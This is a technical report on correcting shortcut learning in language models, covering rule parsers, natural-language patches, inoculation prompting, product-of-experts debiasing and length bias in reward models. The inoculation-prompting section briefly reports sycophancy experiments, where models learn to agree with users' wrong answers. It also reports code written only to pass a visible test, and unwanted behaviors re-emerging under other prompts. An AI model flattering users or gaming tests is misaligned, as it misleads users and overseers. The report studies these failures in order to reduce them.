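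Software can also suggest the code. When a user selects text in *Errudite*, it suggests possible queries, including one that compares the word overlap of two sentences. The ten experts rated these suggestions 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.8 for the query language. Language models can now write predicates from a description, but a user who cannot read code needs another way to check them. In *UNMASK*, 94 of the 395 predicates that reached the code check failed it, even after rewriting. Some that passed still differ from their descriptions. One description refers to contradictory absolute terms in the premise and hypothesis, but the code only checks whether exactly one of the two sentences contains a word such as "never". Showing the user a few examples where the predicate is true and a few where it is false could reveal such a mismatch.

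Even people who can write queries may disagree about what a description means. Wu and colleagues asked ten experts to reproduce a published category of errors, answers with imprecise boundaries. One expert counted answers that were off by at most two words at either end, which covered 22.1% of the model's errors. Another required a high overlap with the correct answer, which covered 13.8%. Across all ten, the share ranged from 13.8% to 45.2%, although on average they rated their confidence that they had matched the category at 4.8 out of 5. They would probably not have noticed that they disagreed if they had only had the written description.

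## Feedback in plain language

A person can give feedback on the overlap shortcut in one sentence: "Do not assume entailment because the words match." This takes no programming, and people often do well with plain language. In Wang and colleagues' study of comment filters, non-programmers caught more unwanted comments by instructing a language model than by writing rules.

The training system still needs a way to act on the sentence. A program can parse it into a formal rule and apply the rule to many texts, or a language model can read the sentence directly, during training or when it makes a prediction. With a parser, people can only state what its grammar covers. A language model accepts any sentence, but it may ignore the sentence, apply it to the wrong texts or follow it only under some prompts.

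### Parsing explanations into rules

In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a parser of this kind to adapt a trained classifier to a new source of text. An annotator reads a text from the new source, labels it and looks at which words the classifier relied on. If that reliance looks wrong, the annotator describes the pattern and says which scores should rise or fall.

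In a description, an annotator can state that a phrase is present, what type it is (such as a verb, a person's name or a negative word) and how it relates to another phrase. For example, one classifier misclassified the sentence "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive. In the explanation, the annotator calls "distressing" X, "than" Y and "attractive" Z, and states that X is negative, Z is positive, X is immediately before Y and Y is immediately before Z. The annotator then labels the sentence negative and asks for a higher attribution score for X.

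The parser's lexicon maps 301 common expressions to 83 predicates, which call 25 functions. Its output is a logical rule whose first half tests for the pattern and whose second half contains the advice. A program runs the rule on unlabeled texts from the new source. It can also accept approximate matches, so the rule above covers "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining". If a rule allows a distance of at most d₀ words and the text has a larger distance d, the match scores

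max(1 − ¼ [(d − d₀) / (|d₀| + 1)]², 0)

For example, a distance of five words scores 0.94 under a limit of three.

Each matching text receives the annotator's label and target scores, which are 0 for a score that should fall and 1 for a score that should rise. For one class, training then minimizes

L = L_label + α [Σ (φₚ − tₚ)² + Σ (φₚq − tₚq)²]

Here φₚ is the attribution score of phrase p, φₚq is the interaction score of phrases p and q (how much masking q changes the attribution score of p), and each t is a target. α is the weight of the advice.

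The parser handled about 85% of the explanations correctly at first, and all of them after the researchers extended its lexicon. On 116 new explanations, it handled 92.2% correctly without further changes.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on hate speech and sentiment. For the two hate speech datasets, HatEval and Stormfront, the new texts were posts from Gab. The table gives BERT-Large's F1 score on the new texts, in percent. For comparison, the researchers also spent the same annotation time on labels alone, and the table shows the best result from three ways of training on those labels.

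| Original data → new texts | Minutes | Explanations | Before | With explanations | With labels alone | With every new text labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → Gab | 80 | 34 | 31.4 | 46.1 | 43.3 | 52.5 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 94 | 40 | 41.9 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 53.8 |
| Music reviews → film reviews | 15 | 29 | 87.7 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 94.4 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the labels that the rules spread to new texts. In the two hate-speech tests with a smaller BERT, these labels alone raised F1 from 29.5% to as much as 46.3%, and from 42.1% to 49.9%. Adding the target scores brought the results to 46.6% and 51.1%.

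The target scores had some effect even without the labels, reaching 39.9% and 45.7%. Attribution targets alone reached 36.8% and 44.6%, while interaction targets alone reached only 31.8% and 43.2%. Interaction targets, the part of the feedback language that goes beyond single words, therefore contributed least, although these tasks depend much less on relations between words than NLI does.

### Shortcuts the grammar can and cannot state

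The expressions that Yao and colleagues describe cover one of this report's four main kinds of shortcut fully and another in part.

| Shortcut | Could an annotator state it? |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | No. The rules describe one text and do not compare two sentences. |
| Length | No. The rules measure distances between words, not the length of a text. |
| Position | In part. A rule can say that X comes before Y, but not that an answer is first in a list. |
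| Syntactic template | Yes, if it is a fixed sequence of part-of-speech tags. |

Describing the template of "Where is Paris located?" would take four statements about parts of speech and three about order, but the advice can only raise or lower the scores of phrases and pairs of phrases. The annotator would have to choose which words should count less, but a model needs "Where" and "Paris" to answer the question.

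A developer could add a function for word overlap, but the advice would still be scores for words and pairs, which cannot exclude this shortcut. The rule could assign a label instead, but examples with complete overlap can have different labels.

### Natural-language patches

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let a language model interpret the correction itself. A patch is a sentence of the form "If c, then q", such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". It should change the prediction for "The tacos were the bomb" but not for a report of a bomb in a restaurant. The corrected prediction for a text x is

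g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

The original model's prediction is f(x), and I(x, q) is a prediction based on both the text and the patch's consequence. The gate, g(x, c), is the estimated probability that the condition holds. If it is close to 0, the original prediction stands.

The researchers trained the gate and the interpreter on examples built from templates. Some contained invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the model had to read the patch to find out whether "wug" was good or bad. People could then add new patches without retraining the model.

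One test used restaurant reviews that praised the food and criticized the service, or the reverse. Each patch specified whether the food or the service should decide the label. The original model's labels matched the patch 52.1% of the time, and the patched model's 79.6%. When a patch did not apply, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same. Putting the same patch in front of the review, without training the model to use it, reached only 55.7%, so the improvement came from the training. The model, T5-large, is far behind current models at following instructions, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

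The closest case to a relational shortcut comes from a model that had to decide whether a text described two people as spouses. It often confused having a child *with* someone and being the child *of* someone, a difference that marks on the word "child" could not have expressed. Seven patches about sons, daughters and widows raised the model's F1 score from 65.5% to 72.9%.

However, six of the seven patches lowered the score when used alone, because the gate often applied them to the wrong texts. With all seven available, the system chose the patch with the highest gate value, which was more often suitable. Even then, the chosen patch's condition was true in only 42.9% of cases where the prediction changed. People had stated the relations correctly, but the model did not reliably recognize them.

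Some corrections are also hard to write in if-then form. For example, the patch "If every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, then the label is non-entailment" would be wrong for 89% of the MNLI pairs it covers. The person wants to say that overlap is not a sufficient reason for "entailment", which leaves the right answer open, but a patch has to supply a label or a fact. A patch about swapped subjects and objects would work better, but it would teach only one part of the task, and the model could still use the shortcut elsewhere. A patch about length may need counting, and Murty and colleagues expect their method to generalize poorly to new types of patch such as this.

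### Written explanations for HANS

Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested plain-language explanations on the word-overlap shortcut. They wrote an explanation for each HANS template. For a passive premise, they explained that one verb is the active form of the other, so the two people swap places. For "if" sentences, they explained that we do not know whether the event happened.

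One BERT model learned to write these explanations, and a second BERT model read each explanation with its sentence pair and predicted the label. The researchers trained the models on up to 16 examples per template and tested them on familiar and withheld templates. The second model always did worse than a classifier trained on the labels alone. With unfamiliar vocabulary, 99% of the explanations from the basic BERT model mentioned people or places that were not in the sentence pair.

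The classifier was much more accurate when given the correct explanations at test time. But the phrase "we do not know" appears only in explanations for non-entailment, so the classifier could have inferred the label from the wording without following the reasoning. Some written explanations did help larger prompted models in He and colleagues' tests, so BERT's weakness at generating text probably explains much of the failure.

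### Asking for the shortcut during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add a sentence requesting the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then remove it when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reasoned that if a model already behaves this way because the prompt requests it, training is less likely to make the behavior a default.

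In one experiment on a shortcut in sentiment analysis, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and tags for the subjects it mentioned, such as food or ambiance. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

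The inoculation prompts described the pattern, for example by saying that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. With the best of six prompts, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost by training on the biased data. Even the worst did substantially better than a baseline that left the training prompts unchanged and told the model at test time that any score was possible in any category. That baseline, which is closer to the usual form of a correction, made only a small difference.

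Specific prompts generally worked better than vague ones. Referring to ambiance as a category worked better than mentioning reviews "about" ambiance, and describing the pattern worked better than telling the model which scores to give. Prompts that named the exact scores did slightly worse, so more detail did not always help. Prompts about food or shoe size protected the model much less, so changing the prompt between training and testing does not explain the whole effect.

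In a second experiment, where the shortcut concerned mentions of food, inoculation did better than the baselines even though the prompts had no tags.

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple account of the mechanism. Let T measure how strongly a model shows a trait. Under ordinary prompts, training with an instruction s changes the trait by about

k (T* − Tₛ)

Here T* is the level the training data reward, and Tₛ is the level the model shows before training with s in the prompt. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without s. Suppose a model starts at 10 on a scale of 100, the data reward 90, and k is 1. Ordinary training adds 80 points. If the instruction s already brings the model to 70, training adds only 20, and the model ends at 30 under ordinary prompts.

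If this account is right, the instructions that best elicit a shortcut should also protect best against it. In the ambiance experiment, the researchers measured elicitation as the untrained model's accuracy on data with the training pattern minus its accuracy on data with the pattern reversed. The correlation between elicitation and accuracy after inoculation was 0.90. The calculation included neutral and irrelevant instructions, which neither elicit the shortcut nor protect against it, so the correlation among relevant instructions may be weaker.

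In three other experiments, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. In a fifth, on code written only to pass a visible test, no prompt elicited the behavior from the untrained model, yet inoculation still reduced it. The account is therefore useful for choosing prompts but does not explain every result.

### Small changes of wording

The sycophancy experiment showed that a small change in wording can matter a lot. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the user was always right. This taught the model to agree with users even when they were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, although most people would take the two sentences to mean the same thing.

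Prompts that asked for praise reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers. A person who describes a related behavior instead of the one they want to correct may therefore correct only the related one.

A later paper, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, tested 16 prompts on a rebuilt version of this task. Some prompts reduced agreement with false answers by up to 55.3 percentage points, but the model genuinely corrected the user in less than 0.6% of responses in every condition. It often refused to answer, or disagreed but kept the user's mistaken reasoning. How strongly a prompt elicited sycophancy beforehand only weakly predicted how well it worked.

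Similarly, a model might stop answering "entailment" for pairs with high word overlap without learning to check who did what.

### Behavior that returns under other prompts

Inoculation can make a behavior depend on the prompt instead of removing it. The inoculated sentiment model relied more on ambiance when a test prompt described the pattern. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a model from showing what it learned when the prompt is removed. This can also suppress behavior the developers want. Rephrasing the training prompts sometimes restored the wanted behavior but often brought back the unwanted behavior.

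Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. The instruction separated two properties that always occurred together in the data.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, used a similar task to suppress the capitals, then tested which prompts brought them back. A prompt's similarity in meaning to the training instruction did not predict this (rank correlations of −0.24 and −0.19 for two model sizes). Similarity in the internal activations they produced predicted it much better (0.90 and 0.92). A developer therefore cannot find the risky prompts just by reading them.

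Telling a model not to do something can make it more likely to do it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used training prompts that contained an invented word, and found that negating those prompts often still brought out the unwanted behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that prompts can restore a behavior by negating the inoculation prompt, copying its structure or sharing its keywords. A user who adds "do not rely on ambiance" to an inoculated classifier's prompt might therefore make it rely on ambiance more. The risk is smaller for a classifier that always runs with the same tested prompt, although the texts it classifies could contain similar cues.

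### Overlap, length, position and syntax

When a review mentions the concept of ambiance, a person could mark the word or its tag. As of December 2026, no published test of inoculation prompting appears to cover word overlap, input length, answer position or syntactic templates.

The closest result on length is about the length of answers rather than inputs. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief responses, using prompts that asked for brevity. The model kept almost all the playfulness but learned almost none of the brevity. When they tried to teach empathy while suppressing playfulness, the model learned neither. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so asking for playfulness had already produced some of the empathy that training was meant to add.

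Overlap could cause the same problem. This would be easy to test by training on MNLI with the instruction "Answer 'entailment' if every hypothesis word occurs in the premise" and testing on HANS without it. But the instruction gives the right answer for most of the pairs it covers, so inoculation might also weaken what the model learns from those pairs about real entailment.

The model also has to be able to follow the instruction. A current language model should easily compare the words of two sentences, but it may be less reliable at counting the words of a long article or recognizing a sequence of tags. BERT and similar classifiers do not follow instructions without special training, so this approach would not suit many of the models that people correct by marking words.

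Developers can also forbid the shortcut at test time when a language model acts as a judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling judges to ignore the order of the answers and to penalize unnecessary length. A judge given this instruction can still prefer the second answer. Developers could test whether the instruction helps by swapping the answers with and without it.

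*Judging the Judges* (2026) compares several ways to reduce bias in five judges and reports statistically significant improvements for five combinations of judge and method on MT-Bench. On LLMBar, a harder set of comparisons, the best single method for three of the judges was telling them to reason before giving a verdict. Nobody has to name the shortcut to give this instruction.

Riché and colleagues use examples of the unwanted behavior instead of an instruction that the model must be able to follow. They train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on these examples alone, attach it unchanged while a second adapter learns the task, and remove it before anyone uses the model. In one test, the training answers were in French but written in a cipher that the model could not produce on request. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, while all three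 versions of the adapter method taught it French without making it reliable at the cipher. None of their nine experiments involved a shortcut in the input, but an adapter trained on overlap would need only examples of the shortcut.

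## Training against a model that knows only the shortcut

A developer can also specify a shortcut by building a second model that can learn little else. This bias-only model receives only the inputs that the shortcut needs, and it learns from the training labels how well those inputs predict the answer. The main model receives the whole text, but examples that the bias-only model already gets right have little effect on the main model's training. After training, the developer uses only the main model.

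The person expresses the feedback by choosing the bias-only model's inputs. They can give it only the hypothesis to express that the premise should matter, or only measures of word overlap to express that overlap should not be enough. Neither choice marks any word as irrelevant, so the main model can still use "actor", "paid" and "judge".

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built a bias-only model for the shortcuts that HANS tests. It is a linear classifier with five inputs for each sentence pair:

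- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- whether every hypothesis word appears in the premise
- the percentage of hypothesis words that appear in the premise
- the average distance in meaning between words in one sentence and their closest match in the other
- the largest of these distances

The first two inputs are predicates, like those that *UNMASK* feeds to its bias-only model. The others vary by degree, and the last two also detect near-synonyms. The person does not have to specify which label the shortcut favors or how strongly, because the classifier learns this from the data.

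### Multiplying the probabilities

Product of experts combines the two models by multiplying their probabilities for each label. If the main model gives label k the probability pₖ and the bias-only model gives it bₖ, the combined probability is

p̂ₖ = pₖbₖ / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ

The sum in the denominator makes the values of p̂ add up to 1. The loss is −log p̂ for the correct label. In Clark and colleagues' version, training changes only the main model.

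Suppose there are two labels, and the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 because the words match. The main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability of entailment is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

| | Correct label: entailment | Correct label: non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, main model alone | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Loss, combined | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Push on the entailment score, main model alone | +0.5 | −0.5 |
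| Push on the entailment score, combined | +0.1 | −0.9 |

The last two rows come from the gradient. A classifier computes a score sₖ for each label before converting the scores to probabilities, and the combined loss changes with this score at the rate

∂L/∂sₖ = p̂ₖ − [k = y]

where the bracket is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Training moves the score in the opposite direction. With the bias-only model, a pair that fits the shortcut has a fifth of its usual effect, while a counterexample has almost twice its usual effect.

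Training against a bias-only model can cancel the overlap shortcut. Of MNLI's overlap pairs, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not. In ordinary training, a main model that gives each pair a 0.5 probability of entailment gets a total push of 1,079 towards entailment and about 131 away from it. If the bias-only model gives these pairs a 0.892 probability of entailment, matching the proportion labeled entailment, the pushes are about 233 in each direction. Overlap alone then no longer moves the main model towards either label, but the model can still reduce the loss by learning what distinguishes the two groups, such as word order.

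He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, reached the same method from another direction. They add the scores of the two models and train the main model to supply what the first one lacks, which is called fitting the residual. Adding scores before converting them to probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Apart from a constant, the loss is

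L = −log p_y + log Σₖ pₖbₖ

where y is the correct label. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second grows when both models give high probabilities to the same labels, so it discourages the main model from copying the bias-only model.

If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, training proceeds as usual. If it gives the correct label a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from that example.

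He, Zha and Wang added a label to the start of each SNLI hypothesis and varied how often they deliberately made it the correct one. When they used the correct label in 90% of the training examples and a random label in the rest, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy on test pairs whose added labels were random. Residual fitting, which trains the main model against a bias-only model, lost at most about five. But if the added label is always correct, the bias-only model can predict every training example perfectly, and the main model can only guess.

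*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) describes a similar limit for a method that compresses the weight changes made by fine-tuning and uses no bias-only model. When a marker in film reviews always revealed the label, compression could only move the model back towards its state before fine-tuning.

### Letting the main model adjust the mixture

Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Let x_b be the features that the bias-only model sees and x_r the rest of the example. If the two are independent once the label is known, then

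P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x_r) P(y | x_b) / P(y)

When all labels are equally common, P(y) makes no difference. The bias-only model supplies P(y | x_b), so the main model best completes the product by learning P(y | x_r), a prediction that does not use the shortcut.

The independence assumption often fails, as a test with artificial tokens shows. In 80% of the examples, the first token of the hypothesis indicated the correct label with 90% probability. In the other 20%, the first token was random. A token at the end of the hypothesis showed whether the first token was informative or random, but the bias-only model saw only the first token.

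The main model learned to predict when the bias-only model would be wrong and adjusted its output to cancel the error. This replaced the original shortcut with a weaker one in the opposite direction: on examples with a random first token, the main model gave the label that token indicated an average probability of 22.5%, below the 33% expected from an unbiased model.

The learned mixture addresses this by letting the main model control the strength of the bias-only model for each example:

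p̂ₖ ∝ pₖ bₖ^g(x)

The main model computes the exponent g(x), which is never negative, from its internal representation of the example. At 0, the bias-only model has no effect, and at 1, the result is the ordinary product. At 2, the bias-only model's 0.9 in the worked example would count as 0.988.

In the artificial test, g(x) averaged 1.91 when the first token was informative and fell to 0 when it was random. Accuracy on test data with random first tokens was 63.2% after ordinary training, 71.9% with the product and 75.8% with the learned mixture. A model trained on data without the shortcut scored 78.9%.

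A task of answering questions about pictures gives a more natural example. The bias-only model received only the type of question, such as "Is this a …?", for which its top answer was "no". The exponent was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" but 0 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" cannot be right.

The method can also fail if the main model learns the shortcut itself and sets g(x) to 0 everywhere. Clark and colleagues therefore tested a version with a penalty that grows as the bias-only model's contribution becomes more even across the labels, which discourages small values of g(x). They chose the penalty's strength using the test sets, so the results for this version are probably optimistic.

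### Weights and softer targets

Example reweighting uses the bias-only model to weight each example instead of multiplying probabilities. The weight is 1 − b_y, where b_y is the probability the bias-only model gives to the correct label. A pair with a b_y of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and a counterexample with a b_y of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.9.

Reweighting works poorly when a shortcut rules out a label without identifying the right one. Clark and colleagues tested a token that matched the correct label only 3% of the time. The bias-only model could eliminate that label but gave each of the other two a probability of about 50%, so nearly all examples had the same weight. Reweighting raised accuracy from 68.1% to only 70.4%, while the product method reached 77.3%.

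Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, made the weights steeper by squaring them, so the two pairs in the example would count for 0.01 and 0.81. On HANS, this improved BERT by 7.4 points, compared with 4.4 for their version of the product. They also extended the product to several bias-only models:

p̂ₖ ∝ pₖ b₁ₖ b₂ₖ … bₘₖ

A person can specify several shortcuts at once by giving each its own model. Mahabadi and colleagues kept the models separate to prevent them from learning relations between the different sets of inputs.

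All these methods reduce what the main model learns from examples that fit the shortcut. Confidence regularization, which Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) introduced in *Mind the Trade-off*, keeps these examples but makes their targets less certain. A teacher model first trains on the data in the usual way. The main model then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities tₖ after this adjustment:

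t′ₖ = tₖ^(1−β) / Σⱼ tⱼ^(1−β)

Here β is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. Suppose the teacher gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.95. The target falls to 0.57 if β is 0.9, but only to 0.93 if β is 0.1. The main model still learns which label is right for a typical overlap pair, but with little confidence.

### Results on HANS and MNLI

The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. The scores are mainly of historical interest, since some newer models do better on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning.

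| Source | Training | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Clark and colleagues | reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Clark and colleagues | product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Clark and colleagues | learned mixture | 64.0 | 84.3 |
| Clark and colleagues | learned mixture with penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 |
| Utama and colleagues | ordinary | 61.1 | 84.3 |
| Utama and colleagues | confidence regularization | 69.1 | 84.3 |

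Utama and colleagues also tested the product, which scored 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on an MNLI test set. Confidence regularization improved the HANS score by almost as much without that loss.

The next table breaks down Clark and colleagues' BERT results by label, averaged over eight runs. Each cell lists accuracy on entailment pairs first, then on non-entailment pairs.

| Training | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
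|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 / 49.0 | 99.6 / 7.9 | 99.3 / 22.3 |
| Reweighting | 67.9 / 77.4 | 84.3 / 44.9 | 81.0 / 59.6 |
| Product of experts | 53.7 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 62.9 | 70.9 / 69.2 |
| Learned mixture | 95.6 / 55.4 | 99.5 / 8.3 | 99.1 / 26.0 |
| Learned mixture with penalty | 92.0 / 65.0 | 98.2 / 13.3 | 98.0 / 30.5 |

With the product, BERT rejected most of the false hypotheses in the overlap group, but also nearly half of the true ones. Its average accuracy over the two labels fell from 72.7% to 67.5%. Reweighting left this average at 72.7%, so it only moved errors from one label to the other. The improvements from these two methods came entirely from the subsequence and constituent groups. In the overlap group, the learned mixture with the penalty did best, averaging 78.5%.

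Clark and colleagues suggest that such losses occur because the main model gets little practice on examples that the bias-only model can solve, which in effect shrinks the training set. Ideally, the main model would have to solve those examples another way, but the product lets it leave them unsolved.

An experiment by Utama and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added the bias-only model back at test time, accuracy on MNLI returned to its original level, and performance on HANS became poor again.

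The loss in accuracy can be much larger when the shortcut gives the right answer for most of the data. Quora Question Pairs asks whether two questions are duplicates, and overlap features alone are enough to answer almost 80% of its training examples correctly. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on it and tested the model on PAWS. With the product, accuracy on non-duplicates rose from 9.8% to 49.9%, but accuracy on duplicates fell from 96.9% to 71.0%. With confidence regularization, accuracy was only 19.8% on non-duplicates but stayed at 91.0% on duplicates.

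The main model also needs something to learn besides the shortcut. When He, Zha and Wang trained BERT against a shortcut model whose inputs included overlap, negation and the difference in length between the sentences, its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. The accuracy of Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, fell further, from 72.2% to 58.8%.

### How much naming the shortcut contributes

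If these methods work because a person has named the right shortcut, a bias-only model with the wrong inputs should help much less. He, Zha and Wang compared a bias-only model given the inputs just described with one given only the hypothesis, which therefore could not measure overlap. The table gives BERT's F1 score for the non-entailment label on HANS, in percent.

| What the bias-only model sees | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
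|---|---|---|---|
| No bias-only model | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Overlap, negation and length | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The overlap features worked better on subsequences and constituents, but the hypothesis-only model worked better on the overlap group, even though it had no information about overlap. Similarly, in *UNMASK*, single words produced much of the improvement that predicates did.

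Some of the benefit does not require a bias-only model. When Utama and colleagues trained BERT to imitate a teacher's unadjusted probabilities, its accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 64.4%, about two-fifths of the improvement from the full method.

The improvement may also be specific to the test. He, Zha and Wang tested BERT on MNLI pairs whose overlap they had reduced by adding the phrase "true is true". BERT's F1 score on entailment pairs was 19.2% after ordinary training and 15.0% after training against the overlap features. The model had become better at rejecting false hypotheses with high overlap, but not at accepting true ones with less overlap. The extra phrase may have lowered BERT's scores in other ways, since the bias-only model did fairly well on this set.

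Reducing a model's reliance on overlap has small and mixed effects on its accuracy on ordinary NLI datasets. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) applied confidence regularization with the HANS features to MNLI and tested the resulting model on four other datasets. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on SICK and 1.4 on SciTail, but fell by 0.5 on RTE and 0.6 on the GLUE diagnostic set.

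### Agreement with the bias-only model

Without a test set such as HANS, a developer might compare the main model's answers with those of the bias-only model. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, did this on SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter language model. The bias-only model used the same architecture but received only the hypothesis. Training against it lowered the main model's accuracy from 89.30% to 89.10% and its agreement with the bias-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%.

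Despite the title, the method does not multiply probabilities. It weights each example by

w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

where c is the bias-only model's highest probability for any label, and ε is a small constant. This ignores whether the bias-only model is right. A hypothesis with "nobody" gets a low weight because the model confidently predicts contradiction, even when the correct label is entailment. The formula therefore reduces the influence of the counterexamples that Clark and colleagues' weights preserve.

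The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret, because even a perfect model would agree with the bias-only model whenever the bias-only model was right. Its agreement would equal the bias-only model's accuracy, which Mathew gives as 45.80% in one place and 57.7% in others. The higher figure cannot come from the same model and test set as the reported agreement. Two models that are right 57.7% and 89.10% of the time must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of the examples, which is more than the reported agreement.

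If 45.80% is correct, ordinary training produced about four points more agreement than a perfect model would have. The corrected model's agreement is slightly below that of a perfect model, so on at least 0.8% of the test pairs it must be wrong where the bias-only model is right. These errors on easy examples account for part of the lower agreement. A developer could exclude them by measuring agreement only on pairs that the bias-only model gets wrong.

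Mathew also tested 150 pairs that combine negation with word overlap. Accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training, a difference of about six pairs. The graph of results against the exponent comes from a simulation, so it is not evidence that 1.5 is the best value.

Agreement covers only a model's answers. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) argues that such training can make information about the shortcut easier to extract from inside the model.

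### Position in question answering

The same approach can express a position shortcut. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. From the 87,599 training examples in SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, they kept the 28,263 whose answer was in the first sentence.

BERT trained on this set had an F1 score of 37.5% on ordinary SQuAD questions. F1 measures how closely the selected words match the correct answer. The score was 85.8% when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1% when it was elsewhere. BERT trained on a random set of the same size scored 85.1% overall, so the position of the answers caused the low score.

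The bias-only model was just a table of how often the answer fell in each sentence. In this training set, the answer was always in the first sentence.

| Training on first-sentence answers | F1, all questions | F1, answer in another sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.5 | 12.1 |
| Product of experts | 42.2 | 18.7 |
| Learned mixture | 81.6 | 79.8 |

The large gap between the two methods may come from how Ko and colleagues defined the table. Their formula sets log b to 1 for words in the first sentence and to 0 for all others. The product therefore makes a first-sentence word only e (about 2.7) times as likely as another word, even though the training answers were always in the first sentence. The learned mixture could strengthen this signal, and its exponent averaged 7.42, which makes a first-sentence word about 1,670 times as likely. The mixture's success may have depended more on correcting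 the overall strength than on adjusting it for each example.

Shuffling the sentences in the training passages was a simpler change to the data and worked just as well. BERT scored 81.9% with shuffling, and the two other models also did better with it than with the learned mixture. Ko and colleagues object that shuffling can damage passages whose meaning depends on sentence order, and that finer position shortcuts could remain.

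The skewed training set was artificial. On the full SQuAD training set, BERT scored 88.6% without a bias-only model, 88.9% with the product and 88.4% with the learned mixture, so the method made little difference where there was little bias to correct. The experiment concerns the position of an answer in a passage, not its place in a list shown to a judge. For a judge, a developer can remove the correlation directly by putting the preferred answer first in half of the training pairs.

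### Length in reward models

For a reward model, the product has a simple form. If the main model gives two answers the rewards R₁ and R₂, and the bias-only model gives them B₁ and B₂, multiplying the two models' probabilities is equivalent to adding their rewards:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(R₁ − R₂) + (B₁ − B₂)]))

A developer could express a length shortcut by making B, the bias-only model, depend only on the number of words. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and B gives it a probability of 0.6. If the main model is undecided, each choice of a longer answer pushes the rewards toward length by 0.4, and each choice of a shorter one pushes them away from it by 0.6. These pushes cancel out over the whole dataset, because 60% of 0.4 equals 40% of 0.6. This would also remove the part of the correlation between length and preference that exists because some longer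 answers are better.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a less direct method. Their bias-only model read the whole answer, but it was small, had a higher learning rate than the main model, and received random noise on its inputs. They expected the noise to obscure the meaning but not the length. They trained both models together, then used only the main one to supply rewards for training a chatbot.

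The resulting chatbots gave shorter answers. In one test, average answer length grew from 513 to 689 under an ordinary reward model, but only to 586 under the corrected one. People preferred the corrected chatbot's answers to the ordinary one's 57.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, though the researchers describe the sample as limited.

| Model behind the reward model | Correlation of reward and length, ordinary | Corrected |
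|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.387 | 0.235 |
| LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.242 |
| Alpaca | 0.179 | 0.135 |

The correlations fell but did not disappear, and for LLaMA the change was small. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not remove the bias completely. The remaining correlation is also hard to judge without an estimate of how much length should matter.

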